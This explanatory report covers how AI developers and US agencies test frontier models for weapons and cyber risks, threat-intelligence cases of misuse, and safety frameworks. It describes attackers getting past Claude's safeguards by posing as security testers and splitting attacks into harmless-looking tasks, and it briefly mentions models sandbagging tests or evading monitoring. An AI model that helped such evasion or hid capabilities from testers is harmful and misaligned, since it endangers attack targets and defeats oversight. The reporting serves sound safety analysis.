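CAISI has begun to commission its own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry, a subject the government chose. The centre developed it with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends, unlike the openly harmful questions in most existing tests.

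Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The refusal results are useful to anyone designing safeguards. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, for the same reason as scores on written biology tests.

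Scale is keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outside chemists from checking whether the questions are good.

### Testing in late 2026

In June 2026, President Trump gave national-security agencies the leading role in judging models' cyber abilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure those abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

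There is a good case for involving the NSA, which has long experience attacking and defending computer networks and employs many people with clearances. But its involvement has made secrecy a much bigger problem for companies in cybersecurity, as it already was in nuclear security. A developer whose model crosses a classified threshold may never learn exactly where the threshold was. The order says the government will share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

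A model can attempt thousands of hacking exercises in thirty days, but some other tests take longer. NNSA's red teaming took a year, and the laboratory sessions of the Active Site trial ran from June to August. The order avoids this problem because it covers only cyber abilities, but a similar plan for biology would not.

The administration finalized the cyber tests at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official did not immediately explain how the government would measure models or report the results. The plan was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

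The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, provide a check. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

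This would be an improvement, but not quite the independent check the federation wants. The centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be reviewing one of their sponsor's agencies. They would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the June order. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its findings again (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

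In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research. The last point is slightly overstated, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out after the reported pause and NIST has also posted an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. If the pause applies mainly to American models, the public is learning most about the models the US government has the least influence over.

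The reporting line matters because the White House has other interests in these companies. It wants American developers to beat China's, and it is in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) notes that many federal agencies still use the model. Testers who answer to political officials could face pressure to exaggerate the danger of one company's model or play down another's. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without published results.

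CAISI has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order in September introduced the term "super intelligence" for AI across the federal government, and NASA has updated its explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* to mention the change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and its agreements with companies are still voluntary.

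NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift. Common practices would be useful because OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology results are almost impossible to compare, since OpenAI reported differences in points and Anthropic reported a ratio.

### Whether a company must act on the results

None of this testing gives the government a veto, so a developer could release a model even if CAISI's testers found that it could seriously help a terrorist. NIST's May announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", and the June order states that it does not authorize a compulsory licensing or approval system for new models.

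A company would have reasons not to ignore a government warning. Its own safety framework might require stronger protections once the company had the evidence, and it would not want to explain later why it had ignored the warning. These pressures are stronger when other people know about the warning, so keeping the test results secret weakens one of the few incentives a voluntary system has.

The government's binding powers come from other laws. On June 12, ten days after the order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both models. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that foreign intelligence services could get hold of the models and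 that people could use them for cyberattacks.

Lutnick also oversees CAISI, so a company that volunteers a dangerous model for testing is showing it to the Commerce Department, which can cut off the company's foreign customers. That may encourage the company to take the testers' advice, but it also gives the company a reason to show them less.

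## Threat-intelligence teams and real adversaries

Threat-intelligence investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for finding out whether attackers are already using a model, which no test can show. They look for misuse by states, criminals and politically motivated individuals.

OpenAI puts its Technical Threat Investigators in the Security department and recruits them in the United States and London. An investigator starts with an ambiguous sign of trouble and works out who is behind it, what methods they use and how they use AI. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own usage records, public sources and data bought from security companies. Investigators then help other teams improve detection and safeguards. One of those teams is Safety Systems, which now includes Preparedness.

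OpenAI asks for experience in threat intelligence, incident response, offensive security or a similar field, and for a record of investigating sophisticated adversaries. Candidates must be able to write scripts and use AI to speed up investigations, but they don't need to have built a model. The pay is $230,000 to $385,000, which includes what OpenAI offered its threat modeler.

OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* has a title similar to those of threat-intelligence jobs, but the work is largely unrelated. The analyst works in Corporate Security and investigates people who might physically harm the company's staff, executives, buildings or events. The job requires at least five years' experience and pays $126,400 to $225,000. Both kinds of analyst search public sources and assess hostile people, but investigating threats against an executive doesn't show what a model can do.

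Anthropic's threat investigators work in its Safeguards organization. According to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page, their leads come from detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, outside intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators ban accounts involved in misuse, identify who was responsible if the evidence allows, and share what they learn with the people who maintain the filters and policies.

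### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The team's best-known case began in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

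The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. This worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems, by which time some of the break-ins had already succeeded. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that the systems had flagged patterns typical of automated chains of tasks.

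Over the next ten days, investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its filters for cyber misuse and began developing an early-warning system for automated attacks. It published the case on November 13.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to break in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per target. Jacob Klein, who leads the threat-intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

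The 90% figure fairly describes Claude's share of the work once an attack was under way, but it leaves out a lot of the human work that the operation required. The attackers first had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to ordinary hacking tools, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. They also had to check Claude's results, which overstated what it had found and sometimes included passwords that did not work.

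### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. This schedule is weak evidence, since it would fit almost any organized group in China and is easy to fake. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but Klein said he could not reveal everything, so outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

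Security researchers mainly complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as web addresses and file signatures, that let organizations check whether they have been attacked. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, found nothing in the report that defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the case but wanted to know how often people had to step in and which tasks AI had really accelerated. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it.

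That reply helps those organizations but not anyone trying to verify the report. Anthropic could evidently have published more. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* notes that the security firm Volexity had released indicators a month earlier in a report on another suspected Chinese group that used language models. The article also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published open models, so LeCun had an interest in the argument too.

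Anthropic also had to correct its summary for general readers, which at first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The speed of the requests was part of Anthropic's evidence that Claude, rather than a person, was doing most of the work. Even the corrected rate is too fast for someone typing, but ordinary automated software could match it.

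Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the 90% figure was hard to accept and that the operation looked like a hybrid, with AI working under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought parts of the account were credible and that the case was worrying even if Anthropic had overstated Claude's autonomy. That concern seems justified, because even if Claude did only half the work, the attackers could take on about twice as many targets with the same staff.

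Convenience is a more likely reason for Chinese spies to use American models than a wish to be seen. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described many users in China with apparent government links, some of whom did routine office work such as formatting daily briefings. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, had earlier suggested to CyberScoop that the spies wanted to be seen, since they had used an American model whose owner was likely to catch them.

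Two weeks after the disclosure, the House Committee on Homeland Security cited the case in calling a hearing (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Anthropic's witness was Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team, not Klein.

### Anthropic's review of eight months of cases

Anthropic published its next full threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the unauthorized copying of Claude's abilities into other companies' models. This time Anthropic published indicators for several cases.

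The method of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker the team investigated, including lone individuals. One Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic linked to a known state espionage group, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to recognize their tools, and automated rewriting could make that defense much less effective.

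Conventional weapons were a new category for the team, which described six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

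The five biological cases are harder to judge because they all involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. One group sought help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A filter blocked the requests, but the group's affiliation with a military institute led Anthropic to investigate further. Anthropic found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and, when Claude refused a question, sent it to a competitor's model.

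Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's better models pushed this person onto its weakest ones, which mostly gave clerical help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses escape the immune system. No filter stopped it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two researchers, who studied toxins, were also rarely blocked. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts' research on new molecules.

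These cases show that government-backed scientists want Claude badly enough to evade its restrictions, but they don't establish that anyone is building a weapon, since vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that filters cannot reliably identify intent and that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

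Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is. The closest thing to a count is an earlier Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts (about 560) had used AI to make attack tools such as malicious software.

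### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has published similar reports since early 2024 that give a less dramatic picture. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that adversaries were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The company described much the same pattern a year later. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre in Latin America run by Russians, and seven invented journalists whose Iranian creators placed nearly 100 articles. OpenAI thought both closely resembled pre-AI operations, with AI making some of the work easier.

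The two companies may be seeing different kinds of misuse. Anthropic's most striking cases are computer break-ins, which an AI agent can carry out largely by itself. OpenAI's recent reports are mostly about propaganda and fraud, where success depends on reaching people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one operation in which posts generated in the same batch received anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, depending mainly on how popular the accounts posting them were.

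OpenAI also tries to measure the effect of what it finds. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI put both in the lowest category on a standard impact scale because most posts attracted little or no attention. The company was candid about this, but it still published a full report on the campaigns. It needs data centres, so it benefits when readers associate criticism of them with foreign propaganda.

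### Correcting the threat models

Expert Insights' *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that its safety teams use information from such cases to improve their threat models. The published cases suggest several corrections to those models.

The biological trials described earlier mostly measured whether a model could help novices. But the scientists in Anthropic's cases already had training, colleagues and often laboratories, and the weapons developers already had hardware and expertise. The relevant measure for them is how much time a model saves, which a trial with novices cannot determine.

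Testers should also expect adversaries to hide the purpose of their work by dividing it up. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance tools, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. A test that scored each request separately would have shown the high refusal rate but not this weakness. In a fraud case, a Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the deception was visible only to someone who could see the whole operation.

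Adversaries also combine models from several companies, which complicates measuring uplift because the tools people already have now include other companies' models. Giving the control group a competitor's model would be more realistic and would usually make a new model's uplift look smaller. But if every company did this, each could report a small uplift while the total danger kept growing.

Anthropic argues that commentators on cybersecurity pay too much attention to AI that discovers new ways to break in, because attackers gain more from speeding up every stage of an operation. The spies who used Claude in 2025 relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools. Testing only whether Claude could find unknown flaws would have missed most of what made it useful to them, while tests on practice networks capture more of it.

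Anthropic has already built tests from one set of findings. Along with the September report, the Frontier Red Team published evaluations of how well models can locate people from fragments of information and engineer weapons such as drones that strike moving targets. Neither ability fits easily into the catastrophic-risk categories in the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic also introduced filters for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

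Investigators' findings are a better reason to add a threat model than to remove one. None of the five biological cases involved a novice trying to make a known weapon, but that could be because the filters deterred such people, the investigators missed them, or there were none.

Investigators also estimate uplift much more loosely than testers do. Anthropic's team looks at how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no control group of the same criminals working without Claude. OpenAI often has to rely on the culprits' own claims. It learned from messages pasted into ChatGPT that a romance scam in Cambodia might be making thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify the figure.

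### What investigators cannot see

A company's investigators see only activity on their own service, and not all of it. Anthropic keeps no record of conversations under its arrangements with some business customers, and the covert biology service used one of these arrangements to hide its traffic. Investigators are also more likely to catch careless people. Anthropic notes that a user who openly states a malicious aim is probably not very sophisticated, so the most capable adversaries may appear least often in its reports.

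Banning an account often achieves little. The operator of the biology service was back within days. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with a local model.

Refusing to help has similar limits. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. OpenAI learned of this only from status reports that the user later asked ChatGPT to edit.

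## How Google DeepMind and other developers arrange the work

Google was tracking hackers long before it had a chatbot. Its Threat Intelligence Group includes Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022 and which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google can therefore learn how attackers behave inside a hospital's or a bank's network, whatever AI model they use. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly start from activity on their own models and get much of their other information from partners and data suppliers.

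Google has used some of that knowledge in its tests. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, studied the group's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company used threat intelligence and expert advice to choose a representative set of attacks, then identified the skills they require: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. It matched 48 hacking challenges from an outside supplier to those skills. Capture-the-flag exercises usually reward players for getting in, even if they would have been noticed, so a team without threat intelligence could easily have overlooked the skill of staying hidden.

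### Testers and councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety team, which was part of the AGI Safety and Alignment group in August 2024, was responsible for dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI had kept its Preparedness and Superalignment teams separate, and Anthropic put its red team in a policy department. Google's arrangement suits dangers that come from the model itself, since the people measuring whether Gemini could evade human control work alongside the people trying to prevent that. It is less obviously useful for biology, where the missing knowledge is about weapons.

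Other testers, who work outside the teams that build the models, run what Google DeepMind calls assurance evaluations. They withhold their test questions from the developers and share only the broad findings, so the developers cannot train a model to pass. The results Google published from these tests for Deep Think concern child safety and other everyday content rules, not weapons.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the evidence and made the release decisions, so it had more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises the chief executive. The council's chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the head of responsibility. King and the heads of security and AI safety research wrote the September post announcing a new version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), which suggests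 that the three departments share the work.

The names have since changed. According to Google's 2026 progress report on responsible AI, a Launch Review forum now approves model releases, and a Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on long-term opportunities and risks. The latest version of Google's framework, from April 2026, refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and does not specify who would refuse a release or whether anyone could overrule them. Outsiders do know who makes the decision at OpenAI, although its experts may have little power.

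### The early warning of August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the model card that normally describes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that the card was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. The results Google eventually published showed that the model had reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but none of its critical levels.

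On August 1, Google DeepMind released Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel, and published its model card the same day. Deep Think was far better than Pro at some tasks, scoring 60.7% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems against Pro's 31.6%. Google DeepMind considered the differences exceptional and ran its full set of evaluations.

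At the time, a model reached the critical level for CBRN weapons if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with someone who had no generative AI.

The easiest tests to run were multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind shuffled the answers over 100 runs so that a tendency to choose the first option, for example, would not affect the score. It reasoned that a model that fails such questions is less likely to help anyone build a weapon, but one that passes still might not be much help. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every set, so these tests could not provide reassurance.

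Specialists then judged Deep Think's written answers to questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some were questions a beginner might ask, and others would challenge someone with a doctorate and years of experience. Deep Think often gave more detail than earlier models and was sometimes more accurate, but it did not consistently get an attacker past all the key obstacles. Google DeepMind did not run this kind of test for chemical weapons and relied on outside testers instead.

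The most influential evidence came from 15 experts, eight from inside Google and seven from outside. They worked through specific scenarios, considering everything an attacker with few resources would need to do. Google DeepMind then asked them how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought that at some stages the model would help substantially more than searching the web.

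The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, which makes their estimates hard to use. Suppose two of them agree that a model doubles an attacker's chances. If one thinks the original chance was 1 in 1,000, the model adds 0.1 percentage points. If the other thinks it was 1 in 20, the model adds five points. The exercise also had no control group, unlike Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4. But Google's experts could consider stages of an attack that nobody could ethically test, while Anthropic's contractors only wrote plans.

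A few independent groups also questioned the model, using their own methods. In interim results, they found that its answers were sometimes specific enough to act on but occasionally contained mistakes that only an expert would spot. Those mistakes offer some protection against the attacker Google had in mind, who is unlikely to be an expert. Google did not name these groups, and the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, notes that it did not name the outside testers of the Gemini app either. That November, Google did name the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of Gemini 3.

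Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and that it needed more study to determine whether the model had reached the critical level. It released the model with extra protections after the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the protections were adequate. All three companies decided within three months to protect against a danger they could not confirm, as Anthropic had made much the same choice in May and OpenAI in July.

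The protections included measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers and limits on how much anyone could use it. An automated system reviewed conversations afterward and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, some of them CBRN experts. Google could disable the accounts of serious offenders. The security of the model's weights already met the standard Google's framework set for the critical level, so the company did not need to improve it.

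Google DeepMind argued that developing a weapon would take many conversations over a long period, giving its monitors many chances to notice. If monitors had a 3% chance of flagging each conversation, independently of the rest, they would have about a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 100 conversations. But an attacker who spread those conversations evenly over ten accounts might lose only one account after the first flag. The investigators' cases described earlier suggest that determined users do spread their work around, including across different companies' models. The argument therefore depends on Google's ability to recognize that several accounts belong to the same person.

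*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes judging a company's safety documents by whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from the measurements to the safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. The Deep Think card allows this fairly well until the last step. Google kept the safety case internal and published no results from its attempts to break the new safeguards, so readers have to trust the council's judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

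### Where later Gemini models stand

Google revised its critical levels seven weeks after the Deep Think release, so later results are not directly comparable. A model reaches the current CBRN level if its help to attackers with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%, the additional expected harm would be ten deaths a year. Google does not say what number would count as severe.

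The new wording covers more attackers but arguably requires more evidence, because a team has to judge people's intentions as well as what the model can do. In April 2026, Google added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN harm that would be significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says this was the first version the company released without a press release.

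For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google DeepMind based its CBRN threat models on published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgement. For cyberattacks, it had subject experts estimate the cost of each step. Cost estimates are useful for combining the results of separate tests. Under the framework that applied to Deep Think, a model reached the critical level for cyber uplift if it cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. A model that did 80% of the work for free would cut the cost only fivefold, because the attacker would still have to pay for the other 20%.

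Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) places the model below the critical levels for both CBRN and cyber, although it reached the cyber alert threshold. The model could give accurate and usable CBRN information, but its instructions for the most important stages were not complete enough to meet the definition of the critical level.

Google now publishes much more about its tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with 20 for the Deep Think card, and devotes about 12 pages to CBRN. The company assessed Argon against both the critical and the tracked level. It also considered whether the model knew it was being tested and deliberately did badly. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it.

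Franzen (2026) reported in October, in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, that Google was first releasing its next model, Carbon, only to selected cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program while it refined its safeguards. Anthropic took a similar approach with Project Glasswing. On November 23, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still did not list one for Carbon.

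Google may have run the tests despite the missing card. But its framework lets it release a model to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. That seems reasonable for checking safeguards with vetted defenders, provided Google completes the full assessment before giving everyone else access.

Google may also consider what rival models can do when it decides whether a wider release is acceptable. If a similar model is already public with few protections, Google considers the additional risk from its own likely to be low. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce when it relaxes its safeguards for this reason, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's weak protections influenced its decision.

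### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, according to METR. Microsoft's main testers are its AI Red Team, which it set up in 2018. By January 2025 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. It tests both models and finished products, looking for ordinary security flaws as well as harmful behaviour. Testing finished products makes sense for Microsoft because it has built many of them on OpenAI's models, and connecting a model to email or company files creates ways to attack it that its developer could not have tested. The team reported that AI graders are less reliable in specialized fields such as cybersecurity and CBRN, which therefore need human experts. Microsoft's 2025 framework covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, but the AI Red Team's record with products does not show how well the company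 assesses those dangers.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, started with the disasters the company wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the abilities that would make them possible. Meta developed the scenarios, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, in threat-modelling workshops with outside experts. A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and Meta would then stop developing it. Because of the word "uniquely", a dangerous model might not reach that level if a competitor's model could do the same. Workshops are a cheap way to consult many specialists, but the company's own staff still have to notice when a new model makes an old scenario more plausible. Meta replaced this policy in 2026 with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model.

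xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control. By the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company was also assessing the model's abilities in CBRN, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20, so, as with GPT-4, the public may have got a more capable model than the evaluators saw. xAI's 2025 risk policy proposed making a "risk owner" responsible for each major danger, such as weapons of mass destruction. This makes it clear who is accountable but shows very little about who does the work, since one owner could have a large team of specialists or none.

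### Counting the staff

The clearest public figures are for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which had 15 researchers and dozens of contractors at the end of 2025. The eight internal experts at Google DeepMind took part in one exercise, so their number is a poor guide to how many people there worked on CBRN risk. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment group reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by 37% so far that year. It had therefore almost doubled (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90), but its size can't be worked out from growth rates alone, and much of the group worked on alignment.

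Even complete figures would be hard to compare, because companies define their teams differently. At the invented company with the ransomware problem, one threat researcher and one engineer designed and ran the first test. Including the engineers who built the filter, the investigators who followed up its alerts and the hired attackers could easily bring the total to 20. Anthropic's threat investigators are in Safeguards, not the Frontier Red Team, and Google's Threat Intelligence Group spends much of its time on attacks that do not involve Gemini. Contractors also complicate the comparison. Seven outside experts who visit for a week do less work than one full-time employee in a year, though they may know things that no employee does.

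AI also does a growing share of the work. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for break-ins, which would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute per transcript.

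## OpenAI's Preparedness team from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team had three or four heads in its first 28 months, depending on how one counts. In July 2024, nine months after announcing the team, OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over but had given up the job by the following spring, when The Decoder described Johannes Heidecke as chief of Preparedness. Heidecke already ran Safety Systems, the larger group that came to include the team. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness.

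Keeping the same leader is useful in this work because a company sets its thresholds long before a model reaches them. Madry had left OpenAI's Preparedness team two years before the company first had to decide whether a model had reached the top level. Logan Graham, by contrast, has run Anthropic's Frontier Red Team since 2022.

### The framework of April 2025

OpenAI replaced its first Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. The new version changed the list of dangers and the consequences of a bad test result. It left the final decision with the chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

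| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
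| **AI self-improvement** | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The new framework dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical role. It also allowed the release of a model rated high if its safeguards were good enough, while the old framework had allowed release only up to medium. Fortune (2025) drew attention to this change, which looks like a relaxation.

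It is partly a change in what the scores mean. Under the old system, the team ran its capability tests again on the protected model. OpenAI now called that flawed, presumably because a model that refuses a test question may still answer a disguised version of it. The team would instead write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well each protection works. In the ransomware example, the 13 networks out of 20 belong in the Capabilities Report, and the attackers' six successes in 50 attempts belong in the Safeguards Report.

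The advisory group reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger protections. It also approves the threat models and decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with the most sensitive parts left out, so a decision to override the group would be hard to hide from staff.

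OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, although most entrants in the Preparedness Challenge had stressed it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would deal with persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Nuclear and radiological threats became a research category, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI also gave less priority to its planned annual safety drills, preferring continuous red teaming.

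Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* was easier to follow than the old one, but it left its most important phrase undefined. It requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" a risk before release and gives examples of suitable safeguards, but does not say how sure anyone must be that they work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon afterwards, praised the clearer thinking but concluded that, because of this gap, the policy was not much of a commitment.

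The rule for Critical models was firmer, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model in 2025 and expected to update the framework before it did. However, it may also relax its safeguards after a rival releases a Critical system without protections, although its summary of the framework mentions only a "high-risk" system.

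One provision that proved far-sighted applied only to cybersecurity. Before OpenAI could widely use a model rated High in that category inside the company, it needed protections against the model itself as well as against malicious users. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to break out of its sandbox or evade monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other danger.

### Safety moves into research

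OpenAI left the framework in place through the first half of 2026 but reorganized its safety teams. On July 10, Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving after two years leading Safety Systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chief Research Officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

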